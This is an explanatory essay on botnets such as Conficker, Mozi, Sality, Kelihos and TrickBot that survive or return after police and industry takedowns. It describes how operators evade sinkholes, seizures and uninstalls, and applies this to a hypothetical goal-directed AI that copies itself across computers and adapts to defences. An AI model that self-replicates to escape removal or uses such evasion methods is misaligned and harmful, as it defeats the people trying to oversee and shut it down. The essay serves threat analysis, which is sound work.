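# Botnets that return after takedowns, and what they show about self-copying AI

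## How botnets work and how they are taken down

A botnet is a network of computers that one group controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Each computer in the network, called a bot, is a laptop, office PC or web server on which the group has installed malicious software, or malware. The people who write the malware, run the servers that control it and sell its use are the botnet's operators. They use the bots to send spam, steal passwords, flood websites with traffic and mine cryptocurrency, and they sell other criminals access to the networks of companies, schools and hospitals.

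Police forces and technology companies have tried to break up botnets since at least the late 2000s. A takedown is an attempt to cut operators off from their botnet by technical, legal or police action. Many takedowns succeed at first, but the operators of TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot, three large botnets attacked between 2020 and 2023, all carried on in some form. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November 2026 police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains behind three other kinds of malware.

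A computer worm copies itself by fixed rules and cannot respond to a defence its author did not foresee. A botnet also spreads from machine to machine, but it has human operators who can change the code, the servers or the method of spread when defenders block it. An AI system that pursued a goal and could copy itself onto other computers might make such changes without human help. The return of botnets after takedowns is therefore evidence about both how hard it is to remove a replicator with an intelligence behind it and how much damage it does while it lasts.

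### One infection, from email to ransom

Suppose a criminal group runs a botnet called Heron. A clerk at a manufacturing company receives an email that looks like a reply about an invoice, opens the attached document and allows it to run. A small program copies itself into an obscure folder and creates a scheduled task to restart itself whenever the computer starts. The clerk's PC is now a bot, and the program sends the operators the PC's name, its Windows version, its antivirus software and whether the user has administrator rights. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) documents these steps in a real program, Amadey.

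Attackers no longer usually break in through email. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that 6% of the intrusions the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with email phishing, compared with 32% that began with attacks on software flaws and 11% with voice phishing. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, not only botnets. Criminals also plant fake downloads in search results, or build web pages that trick visitors into pasting a harmful command into their own computers.

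The new bot gets instructions from a command server (often written C2, for "command and control"), which sends orders to bots and collects data from them. If every bot contacted the main command server directly, anyone who examined one infected PC could find the server's address, so operators put relays in between. FBI affidavits describe the same three tiers in two botnets, Emotet (US Department of Justice, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, 2021) and Qakbot (US Department of Justice, warrant application, 2023). Tier 1 consists of other people's machines, used without their knowledge. Emotet used hacked web servers, and Qakbot used infected computers with an extra relay module. The operators rent the servers in Tiers 2 and 3. Tier 2 passes messages along, and Tier 3 holds the control panel.

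Heron follows this pattern. The malware on the clerk's PC contains a list of Tier 1 addresses and the encryption keys for talking to them. It tries the addresses in turn at short intervals. According to the affidavits, the interval was one to four minutes for Qakbot and about fifteen for Emotet. Orders from the control panel travel down through the tiers, and the clerk's data travels back up.

Heron's operators sell access to the clerk's PC to a ransomware group, which carries out the extortion. The group's members move through the company's network, copy its files and then encrypt the originals. They demand payment for unlocking the files and for keeping the stolen copies private. The botnet's operators receive part of the ransom, and their share can be large. The 2023 affidavit describes a victim that paid about $100,000, after which roughly $48,000 reached an address the botnet's administrators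 had supplied.

Defenders used to have some time between the first break-in and the hand-off to a second group that had bought access. According to Kutscher, the median gap fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because sellers increasingly install the buyer's tools during the initial infection. In 2025, 30% of the ransomware cases Mandiant handled began with an earlier compromise of this kind, double the share in 2024.

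### Why criminals rent a loader

Heron is a loader, which is malware used mainly to install other malware, often for paying customers. A customer supplies a program, and the loader's operators deliver it to computers they already control. The customer doesn't need to run a spam campaign, set up a relay network or know how to get past antivirus software. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) compares the trade to an assembly line, in which one tool gains access, another steals credentials and other people turn the results into money.

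Between August 2010 and February 2011, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services that sold infections by the thousand. For their paper, *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, they wrote programs that imitated the services' own downloaders and collected more than a million of the files that customers had paid to distribute. Of the 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 spread through such services. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the countries in most demand, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest. The paper concludes that at pennies per machine, an operator who lost a botnet to a takedown could afford to buy a new one.

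The services that rented out infected PCs did not promise exclusive use of them, and every extra program on a PC made its owner more likely to notice and clean it. Customers also had to keep disguising their files to avoid detection, and repackaged them every 11 days on average.

### What each kind of takedown removes

The simplest method is to seize the servers. Police remove Heron's Tier 2 and Tier 3 machines from their data centres, or persuade the hosting companies to switch them off. The operators lose their control panel and any data they had not backed up, and investigators may gain encryption keys and payment records. The clerk's PC remains infected and keeps trying the addresses on its list. Tier 1 is harder to clear because its machines belong to victims. In the November 2026 operation, police took down 14 servers behind a program called Gootloader but had to clean 681 hacked websites.

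A court can also order other companies to disconnect the servers. *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot* (Schneier, 2020) quotes Microsoft's account of a US court order that year. The order allowed Microsoft and its partners to disable the internet addresses of TrickBot's command servers, make the data on them inaccessible, suspend services to the operators and block their attempts to buy or lease more servers. A hosting company can turn down a request from someone who claims to be a victim, but if it refuses a federal court order, it may have to justify itself in court, as the Honeynet Project's *Thoughts on the Microsoft's "Operation b71" (Zeus botnet civil legal action)* (2012) explains. Unlike a seizure, such an order can also obstruct the operators' attempts to replace the servers, but it works only on companies that the court can reach. *Assessing the Aftermath*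 (2025), a study of action against services that sell website-flooding attacks, notes that legal work is much slower across borders.

Defenders can redirect bots to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, so that the operators cannot reach them. *SinkMiner*, by Rahbarinia, Perdisci and colleagues, describes the standard method. If Heron's bots look up a domain name rather than use a numerical address, defenders change the record that links the name to a server, and the bots contact the sinkhole instead. The sinkhole also gives defenders a list of victims to warn. The bot stays on the clerk's PC, though, and the operators are cut off only for as long as the defenders control the domain name.

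Operators have two well-known ways to get around sinkholes. One is to have the malware calculate a new set of domain names every day. A presentation by Britain's National Crime Agency (2014) describes malware that generated 1,000 possible names daily across seven endings, from .com to .ru. The operators needed to register only one of them. Defenders could predict the whole list, but blocking it required US court orders for four registries, a manual review at the British registry and a separate approach to Russia.

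Operators can also build a peer-to-peer botnet, whose bots pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to seize. A sinkhole can still disable such a botnet. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes how defenders fed false lists of neighbours into a network of 50,000 to 75,000 machines. The lists spread from bot to bot until the infected computers could communicate only with a police server.

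A forced uninstall goes further, because it changes the victim's computer. The 2023 affidavit sets out a four-step plan, which is easier to follow with Heron's three tiers in mind. Agents first identify the current Tier 1 machines. They then use the malware's commands and the operators' keys to order each machine to replace its relay module with one the FBI has written, which has a new key that shuts the operators out. Next, they point Tier 1 at an FBI server, which sends ordinary bots an uninstaller when they next make contact. The server also records the victims' addresses so that somebody can notify them, but it passes nothing on.

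Even this is only a partial cleanup. The FBI's program disconnected computers from the botnet but left in place any ransomware or password stealer that had arrived through it. A similar police file can reach only machines that are switched on and making contact. In the Emotet operation, about 2,000 US computers had received the file after three and a half weeks, but thousands more known to have been infected had not. The method remains in use. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the court-authorised removal of malware from more than 100 servers.

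Arrests take away the labour and knowledge of whoever is in custody, whereas the measures described so far act only on machines. A charge or warrant alone does not remove anyone from the group. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) reports international arrest warrants against 20 people in a single week's action, but that does not mean all 20 were in custody. This matters because operators who escape prosecution may revive a botnet and make it harder to take down the next time, as *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out.

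Finally, police can seize money. The operation that Eurojust describes also seized more than €3 million in cryptocurrency. Such a seizure takes savings that the operators could use to rent servers, pay colleagues or buy new infections, but it doesn't stop them from earning more.

### What "the botnet came back" can mean

Heron includes the infected machines, the servers, the source code, the group and its skills, and the customers and the income they bring. A takedown can destroy some of these while others survive.

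Machines can stay infected for years after a takedown. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that many of the routers infected with VPNFilter malware were still compromised two years after its disruption. Servers are the easiest part to lose and, since operators rent most of them, probably the easiest to replace. Police can never be sure they have found every copy of the source code, which can remain in circulation even after the group breaks up. Caballero and colleagues found several malware families on sale as kits. Each buyer could run a separate botnet, so a familiar name in antivirus statistics does not prove that the same people are at work. The group keeps its skills unless its members are in prison or give up. A ransomware gang that bought access from Heron before a takedown will still want access afterward, and will go elsewhere if Heron cannot supply it.

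With these five in view, a return can take three forms.

Repair means restoring control of a botnet while part of it still works. Suppose police seize Heron's Tier 3 server and all but one of its Tier 2 servers. The operators use the remaining Tier 2 server to send the Tier 1 machines the address of a replacement server, and within days the clerk's PC is receiving commands again, though its owner has opened no new attachment. Repair depends on the machines already infected and a working route to them, so the operators have to act before defenders close that route.

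Rebuilding means creating a new botnet after losing the old one, with whatever code, people or partners remain. Suppose instead that a forced uninstall has reached almost every bot. The operators still have the source code, so they revise it and either pay the operators of another loader to spread it or start a new email campaign. At the prices Caballero and colleagues recorded, infecting 100,000 machines in the most expensive countries would have cost $10,000 to $18,000. The clerk's PC would join the new botnet only if someone infected it again.

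Substitution means continuing the same criminal business by a method that doesn't use the old botnet. Heron's operators might abandon their malware, phone a company's employees while posing as its IT department, persuade them to grant access, and sell that access to the same ransomware groups as before. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), an indictment of Qakbot's alleged leader, describes a similar scheme. It alleges that the group flooded employees' inboxes with subscription emails, then contacted them and offered to fix the problem.

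Only repair needs the old bots, but all three forms need people who notice the loss and work out a response. That human involvement makes them relevant to the question of intelligence behind a replicator in a way that the mere survival of infected routers is not.

Counting servers is not enough to distinguish repair, rebuilding and substitution. StealC, a password stealer that its makers rent out, lost infrastructure in an operation during the week of 15 to 19 June 2026, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026). Otto reports that in November investigators dismantled another 102 servers tied to StealC. Those could be replacements set up by the operators, servers that the first operation missed, or servers set up by new customers. An investigator also has to know whether the old bots reconnected, whether the malware had to infect machines again, and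 who was collecting the money.

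## Copying with and without an operator

Repair, rebuilding and substitution depend on people, but malware can also spread and last for years without anyone running it. A blind replicator is a worm or other program that copies itself by fixed rules and cannot respond to countermeasures its author did not foresee. In intelligence-backed replication, an agent notices countermeasures and changes the code, the servers or the method of spread to get past them. In a criminal botnet that agent is a group of people, though the definition does not require this.

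Malware can seem to adapt to defences because its programmers often write responses in advance. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten describe Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008. It switched off Windows updates and antivirus programs, blocked access to security websites, and tried 250 new domain names every day in search of instructions. Its programmers had written all of these rules beforehand, though to the owner of an infected PC it might have looked as if an opponent was improvising. When defenders took over the domain names, the copies already on people's computers could not come up with a new response.

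Biological viruses adapt without intelligence, because copying errors produce variants and natural selection keeps the ones that spread. Malware normally copies its working parts exactly, so a worm that fails against a new defence today will still fail against it next year unless somebody rewrites it.

### Copying, adapting and pursuing an aim

A successful criminal botnet makes copies, adapts and pursues an aim, but these three abilities come from different sources. Making copies means getting working code onto another machine. Adapting means changing the code or the method after a defence has blocked it. Pursuing an aim means choosing actions expected to achieve it and dropping those that don't.

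| | Making copies | Adapting to new defences | Pursuing an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Each copy finds and infects further machines | Only if its author releases a new version | None of its own |
| Human-run botnet | Mostly the operators' work, through emails, fake downloads and paid installations | The operators | The operators, usually for money |
| Goal-directed AI that copies itself (hypothetical) | The AI would move its own files and start them elsewhere | The AI | The AI |

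TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot belong in the middle row. Most of their bots did not infect other computers as a worm does. According to Fortune (2024), which reported on a police operation against TrickBot and four similar programs, such malware usually arrives in emails with infected links or attachments. People have to write those emails and keep changing them as filters improve. If the operators all stopped work, the bots would keep contacting the command servers, but their number would start to fall. A loader is weaker than a worm in this respect and depends almost entirely on people to persist.

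Operators also have a reason to stop copying when it no longer serves their aim. A group that wants money can abandon its botnet for a better method, as Qakbot's operators allegedly did when they began posing as IT staff, or it can decide that a comeback isn't worth the effort. A worm with no operator has nobody to make that decision, so it keeps scanning for victims long after it has stopped being useful to anyone.

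A self-copying AI would combine in one piece of software all the abilities that a botnet divides between its operators and their program. Operators put only a small program on each victim's computer and make the decisions elsewhere, whereas the AI would have to find machines capable of running it. This classification does not cover how much of the operators' work present AI systems can do.

### A model of growth and removal

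A small model helps to show what an operator adds. Let N be the number of infected machines and K the number that the malware can reach. Each infected machine infects others at a rate b, and owners and defenders clean or replace infected machines at a rate d. Then

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

The left-hand side is how fast N changes. On the right, d is the removal rate. The bracketed term is the share of reachable machines still uninfected, so growth slows as targets run out.

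If b is larger than d, the population settles at K(1 − d/b), where new infections and removals balance, and if b is smaller, it dies out. Without an operator, a population that reaches zero stays there, because every new infection in the model comes from an existing one. An operator can raise b again by finding another software flaw or a more convincing lure. An operator can also restart from zero by infecting a first batch of machines without relying on ones already infected, much as Emotet's operators restarted their botnet from almost nothing.

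In an invented example, a botnet has b = 0.5 and d = 0.1 a week, and K = 100,000. While targets are plentiful, each infected machine causes one new infection every two weeks on average, and each week owners clean about a tenth of the infected machines. The botnet settles at 100,000 × (1 − 0.1/0.5), or 80,000 machines.

A software company then releases a patch that cuts b to 0.05. The botnet loses nearly 7,000 machines in the first week and half its population in about nine weeks. After a year, about 3,400 machines remain. With no operator, the number keeps falling but takes about four years to drop below one.

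Suppose instead that the operator waits until the old botnet has gone, finds a new method that restores b to 0.5, and uses it to infect 1,000 machines. The number of infected machines after t weeks is 80,000/(1 + 79e^(−0.4t)), which passes 40,000 when t = ln 79/0.4, or about 11 weeks.

The operator needs both the seed machines and the new method. If b stayed at 0.05, the 1,000 machines would dwindle by about 5% a week. Seeding is probably the cheaper step, given the prices Caballero and colleagues recorded for infected machines. Restoring b takes someone with the skill to find another way in, or the money to buy one.

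Several of these quantities changed as Kimwolf, a recent botnet of household devices, spread. According to Krebs on Security (2026), criminals used an older botnet, Aisuru, to seed it in October 2025. Kimwolf could infect devices inside a home network, so it could reach many more of them. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the flaw that made this possible, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat. Other groups then copied the method and competed for the same devices, so each group had fewer left to infect.

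The equation suits malware that spreads from machine to machine. For a loader spread by email, the number of new infections depends more on how many messages the operators send than on how many bots they have. Replacing the first term with a constant s gives dN/dt = s − dN, and the population settles at s/d. In the invented example, 8,000 infections a week would sustain the same 80,000 machines. If the operators stopped sending messages, the botnet would halve about every seven weeks, even without a patch. Many real botnets fall between these two versions, because the bots themselves send some of the spam.

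### Conficker after its makers lost control

For Conficker's first few months, its developers kept improving it. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. On 29 December 2008, the developers released a second version that could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

An industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, then set out to register or block every domain name the bots would try. The group twice made small errors in March 2009, and the worm's creators used them to move part of the botnet to a third version. This version drew on 50,000 names a day instead of 250 and could pass updates directly between bots. In April they used the new version to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people paid. This is an example of adaptation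 in the record, since the code changed within weeks to counter a specific action by defenders.

The worm's creators nonetheless lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it, but it kept growing. Asghari and colleagues analysed logs from the sinkholes that had replaced the command servers, covering 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the fake antivirus campaign. The researchers attributed the timing of the peak to the worm running out of vulnerable machines. In mid-2011, police arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus scheme, but infections were already declining.

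That decline was slow. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, so it took about 18 months to halve. Across countries, the yearly decline ranged from 23% to more than 50%. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had cut the botnet off, and an estimate for 2019 was about half a million.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national programmes to help internet providers warn infected customers, but Asghari and colleagues found no effect on how fast infections fell. One possible reason is that providers saw little point in cleaning up a botnet that nobody controlled. Infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

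This history doesn't quite fit the simple model. With b, d and K all constant, a population that has reached its plateau stays there, so something must have changed for Conficker to decline. Perhaps old PCs went out of use and K shrank, or owners gradually removed the worm faster than it could reinfect them. Asghari and colleagues tried standard epidemic models and rejected them, partly because constant rates are a reasonable assumption over a few weeks but not over six years. For some countries, quite different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well. They settled on a curve that describes the growth and decline without explaining them. A count of infected machines is therefore not enough to tell whether an operator has stopped infecting new ones or defenders have become better at cleaning up.

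The surviving Conficker network was almost worthless to its makers, who could neither send it orders nor install anything through it, but it could still be useful to others. 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a botnet built for bank fraud, also appeared in the Conficker logs over six weeks in late 2014. Matching the addresses day by day reduced the overlap to 6%, still far more than expected by chance. A computer that has carried a worm unnoticed for six years is likely to be open to other malware, including malware whose operators are still active.

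### A botnet that renews itself

Much of Conficker's long survival is due to old machines that nobody has cleaned. Mozi's infections, by contrast, are mostly new. Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that first appeared in 2019. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the malware down on the devices that received it. Two years later, in *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still counted about 12,500 infected devices a day, close to the figures other researchers had found in 2019 and 2022.

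The median infection in their data lasted about ten hours and the mean about two days, so Mozi must replace most of its infected devices every few days to stay the same size. It can do this because every infected device stores a copy of the malware, scans the internet for vulnerable devices and passes the copy on. A small core of long-lived devices keeps the network connected. Throughout the measurements, 83 devices remained active, and 71% of the others had listed at least one of them as a contact.

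None of this requires an operator. Mohammed and colleagues looked for signs of one. They found five versions of the malware and five sets of instructions in circulation, and no new ones appeared while they were watching. The newest flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022. In the model, b is still high enough to balance d, years after anyone last improved the malware.

Mozi even grew in places. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. The researchers suspect that someone had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices. The likelier cause was an increase in K, though an analyst who saw only the sudden rise might have taken it for a new campaign.

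Mozi's makers might be able to start using it again. Many of the infected devices still try to report to an address in their original instructions, and that address was offline but still registered. Cleaning the devices, or cutting them off from one another, would therefore be worthwhile even if nobody is using them now.

### Sality: 23 years and one redesign

Sality is a harder case than Conficker or Mozi because its operator never left. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files. Those early versions recorded what victims typed, collected their stored passwords and emailed the results to the attacker through mail servers in Russia (Falliere, 2011, *Sality*). The virus spread when somebody copied an infected file to another computer and ran it there, so it could spread without a spam campaign or any other effort from its operator.

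The operator's big change was adding peer-to-peer communication in 2008. *Sality 2003* (Kleissner, 2015) lists two early test networks that died out, a third network created in 2009 and a fourth created in 2010. The last two were still running in 2015.

In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues studied these two networks in 2012 and found them unusually hard to attack. Instead of relying on a central server, each bot kept a list of other bots and asked them about every 40 minutes for new web addresses from which to download malware. The operator signed these messages cryptographically, so defenders could not forge an order to uninstall. Defenders also could not easily insert a sinkhole into the lists, because each bot rated its contacts by past behaviour and replaced only those with low ratings. When asked for contacts, a bot gave out just one, chosen at random, which made the network slow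 to map. Defenders could displace only one entry on a bot's list for each internet address they controlled.

The same study suggests that the operator could change little once the network was running. The fourth network used the same protocol as the third but fixed a serious flaw in how bots downloaded files. At least two years after that fix, on a single day in November 2012, the researchers' sensors received contacts from about 912,000 internet addresses on the third network and 96,000 on the fourth. The flawed network was still more than nine times as large. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the operator could not patch the protocol on machines already infected, and it stayed the same until the end.

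This gave defenders years to study a botnet that wasn't changing. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike fed false entries into the bots' lists of "super peers", the publicly reachable machines that passed information around the network. The bots could no longer communicate with one another or with the operator. Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher and one of Rossow's co-authors, called it the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Many peer-to-peer botnets have a second channel to fall back on, but Rossow and colleagues had found none in Sality.

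Bots might still have fetched malware from web addresses they already knew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* explains that American agencies therefore seized Sality-linked domains in the United States, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

CrowdStrike first counted more than 15,000 infected computers cut off by the operation. A few days later, the company's page listed more than 33,000, according to Smith in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*. Either number is a small fraction of the botnet's former size, though nobody knows that size well. Europol reported up to a million machines at the peak and more than 11 million internet addresses over the botnet's lifetime, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026).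 In 2015, Kleissner estimated about four million infections. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, gives the 11 million as devices, but one computer can use many addresses. Asghari and colleagues noted that a home connection in Germany typically got a new address every day.

Sality shrank by well over 90% while it still had an operator, though not a very active one. The Record reports that for about the last eight years, Sality mainly distributed EggJagger, a program that detects when a victim copies a cryptocurrency wallet address and replaces it with the thief's. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000, or roughly $19,000 a year. That is about three times what Qakbot's administrators received from the single ransom described earlier. CrowdStrike considers it enough to support one person with few expenses, and adds that other malware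 may have earned more. Kapko notes that the company also linked Sality to three attacks that flooded websites with traffic, possibly for personal or political reasons.

Someone ran Sality, choosing what it installed and collecting the proceeds, but it needed little help from that person to copy itself. The public record contains no major redesign after 2010. Sality may have lasted so long because its original design was good and because, by its later years, it was too small to attract much attention, though police had been working on it since at least 2017.

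The authorities announced no arrests and have not named the operator. CrowdStrike calls the botnet irrecoverable, which is plausible for the old bots because they have no route back to the operator. But the operator presumably still has the code and could use it to build a new botnet. There had been no prominent reports of a comeback by early December 2026, but three months is too short to rule one out. The malware remains on the isolated computers, and any copy of EggJagger already running there may continue to swap wallet addresses.

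Kelihos, the spam botnet that defenders disabled with false lists of neighbours, first appeared three months after researchers took over its predecessor, Waledac, in September 2010. According to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, the operators rebuilt the botnet in a more robust form after each of several more takeovers, until the fifth and last version fell in April 2017. But they did not always fix what had let defenders take over the botnet before they brought it back. Rossow and colleagues found that the third version used essentially the same protocol as the two that defenders had already taken over, and judged that the same attack would work again.

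Even so, someone was plainly responding to each loss of Kelihos, because each new version followed a particular takeover. That makes Kelihos much better evidence of intelligence-backed replication than Sality, although it lasted about a quarter as long. Sality shows that a botnet can survive for 23 years with few changes from its operator, and Conficker and Mozi show that infections can persist after the operation ends.

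## TrickBot: repair while under attack

TrickBot's operators had to repair their botnet in autumn 2020 while it was still under attack, whereas the operators of Kelihos rebuilt theirs after each takeover had ended. Over about seven weeks, TrickBot's operators lost most of their servers and an unknown number of bots, but kept collecting ransoms.

TrickBot appeared in 2016 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, of the security firm Check Point, describe it as the successor to Dyre, whose operators the Russian authorities had arrested. TrickBot's makers put most of its functions into separate plugins, which they could send to a bot as needed. The security firm ESET (2020) collected 28 plugins, and differences in how they had been compiled pointed to several developers. In March 2020 the operators stopped sending out the bank-fraud plugin by default,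 which ESET took as a sign that they were turning to ransomware. By that autumn, attackers mainly used TrickBot to get the Ryuk and Conti ransomware into the networks of companies and hospitals.

### False instructions and invented victims

On 22 September 2020, TrickBot's own command servers began sending bots a false configuration file. The file normally lists the servers a bot should contact. This one listed 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, so a bot that accepted the file would try to contact the PC it was running on. Intel 471 followed these events by running programs that imitated bots, and describes them in *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020).

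Soon afterwards the command servers stopped answering properly. They came back later that day, sending the false file at first and then a correct one. According to an article about the group's leaked chats that CCStartup reposted, a member nicknamed Hof concluded that the problem was sabotage. Hof reached this conclusion 17 days before The Washington Post named a culprit, which would make it the day of the attack.

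The correction could reach only bots that were still checking in. Intel 471 thought it very likely that the group had lost several thousand bots. *WIZARD SPIDER Update*, titled with CrowdStrike's name for the group, reports almost 10,000 downloads of the false file. That is about 1% of the million or more computers that TrickBot had infected since 2016. The file probably reached a larger share of the bots active in September, since owners must have cleaned or replaced many of the older machines.

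On 1 October the servers sent out a false file again, and this time the repair took longer. The operators had evidently put the right files back without shutting out whoever had changed them. In *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, the legal scholar Robert Chesney (2020) pointed out that the operators, in regaining control of their botnet, might also be restoring the attacker's ability to hijack it.

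At about the same time, somebody filled the operators' database with invented victims. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) cited Alex Holden of Hold Security, who said that the database held data from 2.7 million PCs at the end of September and appeared to hold data from more than seven million by 1 October. Many of the false records used machine names from the US Department of Defense and large banks, which a ransomware group would want to look at first. Intel 471 could not confirm that the false records had been added, but expected break-ins to slow down if the operators could not filter out such records. Holden thought the main effect was annoyance. One ransomware group that relied on TrickBot said it would double its demand to a victim in response.

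On 9 October, the Washington Post attributed the sabotage to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world's largest botnet* (Nakashima, 2020) cited four unnamed officials, who did not expect the operation to dismantle TrickBot permanently. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day* also had confirmation from an unnamed official. Cyber Command declined to comment, so the attribution rests on anonymous sources. Officials feared that criminals would use TrickBot to plant ransomware in election systems before the vote on 3 November. Using up the operators' time and money until then was an aim in itself.

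By that measure the early results were mixed. Holden told KrebsOnSecurity on 10 October that the group had lost contact with many of its bots but that its ransomware business was almost back to full strength. The group still had the passwords and financial data it had stolen.

### Servers lost and replaced

Microsoft announced its court order against TrickBot's servers on 12 October. At first, Microsoft seemed to have targeted the wrong servers. Intel 471 found that TrickBot's operators were listing 50 server addresses that day, 19 of which worked. Only four of the addresses in Microsoft's filing were on that list.

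TrickBot's operators were already looking for new bots. On 14 October Emotet's operators began a spam campaign, and the PCs it infected received orders to download TrickBot. TrickBot's operators also issued a new list of its plugin servers, with 15 new addresses and two old ones. The list included an address on Tor, a network that hides a server's location. Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020) concluded the next day that TrickBot had resumed normal operations. CrowdStrike also found that activity had returned to its usual pace, and knew of more than a dozen ransomware cases involving the group since the disruption began.

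These judgements came too early, because Microsoft and its partners kept disabling servers. According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot*, the company disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one. By 18 October, it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%. The seven original servers still running were hacked household or office devices, mostly routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners.

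Microsoft went back to court for further orders as the new servers appeared. It could find a server, identify the hosting company, choose a legal route and have the machine disabled in less than three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. A new server was of little use to the operators unless it stayed up long enough for bots to find it.

The 94% is Microsoft's own count and covers only servers Microsoft knew about, but Intel 471's findings support it. When Emotet delivered a fresh copy of TrickBot on 19 October, none of the 16 servers listed in it responded. *Global Trickbot disruption operation shows promise* (2020) lists only a few other working servers, in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. By 6 November, Intel 471 could find none (*Trickbot down, but is it out?*, 2020). Three days later, a spam campaign began distributing a new version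 of TrickBot.

The security firm Proofpoint (2020) found that TrickBot's decline had started before Microsoft's announcement. It saw at least 37 command servers in use in early September and about a dozen by early October. TrickBot's email campaigns shrank from 4,000 or 5,000 messages each in early September to about 1,000 after 12 October. Proofpoint's server counts are lower than Microsoft's total of 128 partly because Proofpoint counted servers in use at one time, while Microsoft included replacements that lasted only hours.

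### Back within days, and cut off from old infections

In mid-October, some researchers said TrickBot was back and others said its operators had lost their bots. Both could be right if the first group was monitoring new infections and the second was monitoring older ones. Suppose TrickBot infected one PC in August and another, through Emotet, on 14 October. The August PC has a list of servers that Microsoft has since disabled, or a false file that gives the PC's own address as the server, so it keeps trying to connect and gets no answer. The October PC has a new copy of the malware with newer addresses, so it can receive orders as long as one of those servers stays up.

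The Record's *TrickBot Operators Show Signs of Pivoting After Takedown Attempt* quotes an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future who thought the operators had to go "back to square one", even as their spam resumed. In the terms used earlier, they had started by repairing the botnet and were now also rebuilding it. Nobody has published a count of the old bots they recovered.

TrickBot's operators also sometimes kept access to a victim's network after losing their bot there. Microsoft (2020) describes one intrusion in which the attackers had control of a PC eight and a half hours after its user opened a harmful attachment. They then searched the network for more valuable machines and stole more passwords. TrickBot's operators chose promising networks for this kind of intrusion, installed other remote-control tools there and left themselves several ways back in. Disabling TrickBot's servers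 closed only one of those ways. Intel 471 concluded that the group had kept its access to networks where an intrusion was already under way.

The group could also start an attack without TrickBot. In many Ryuk attacks that autumn, investigators found BazarLoader where they would previously have found TrickBot. BazarLoader was a newer loader that shared code and servers with TrickBot. The group had begun this switch before Microsoft acted, since it had released a new version of BazarLoader in September.

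On 26 October a manager nicknamed Target proposed attacking American clinics that week and mentioned 428 hospitals. Four days later, the group received 301 bitcoin, then worth more than $4 million. CoinDesk (2022) reports that this was most likely a ransom from Ridgeview Medical Center in Minnesota. A week after the payment, Intel 471 could find no working TrickBot server. Counts of servers and bots are therefore a poor measure of how much harm the group was doing in those weeks.

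### What the operators had prepared

Some of TrickBot's resilience was in place before September 2020, but most of it needed people to make use of it.

| Problem | Prepared beforehand | Done during the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bots cannot reach their servers | A backup domain name and a Tor address | Operators keep control of the domain and point it to a server |
| Defenders disable servers | Several layers of servers, including hacked routers | Operators try to add at least 59 servers and send out new lists |
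| The group loses bots | Finished malware and an existing link with Emotet | Emotet delivers new copies, and other spam campaigns begin |
| TrickBot becomes unreliable | BazarLoader, and other tools in chosen networks | Attackers use BazarLoader to deliver ransomware |

The backup domain was on EmerDNS, a decentralised system in which no registry can suspend a name. A bot that had lost its usual servers could look up the domain to find a new server. But if defenders had removed every server, the operators would first have had to build another and point the domain to it. Like Conficker's daily list of domain names, the fallback depended on the operators to provide a working server.

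Human judgement mattered most where the prepared defences had failed. People had to recognise the false file as sabotage, decide which servers to replace, and turn to another criminal group for new infections. According to The Record, the operators also changed the design of their network, relying less on hacked MikroTik routers and no longer using a port, or connection number, that may have made their servers easier to spot. Recorded Future's analyst called these the biggest changes to TrickBot in two years, during which its infrastructure team had done the minimum needed to keep it running.

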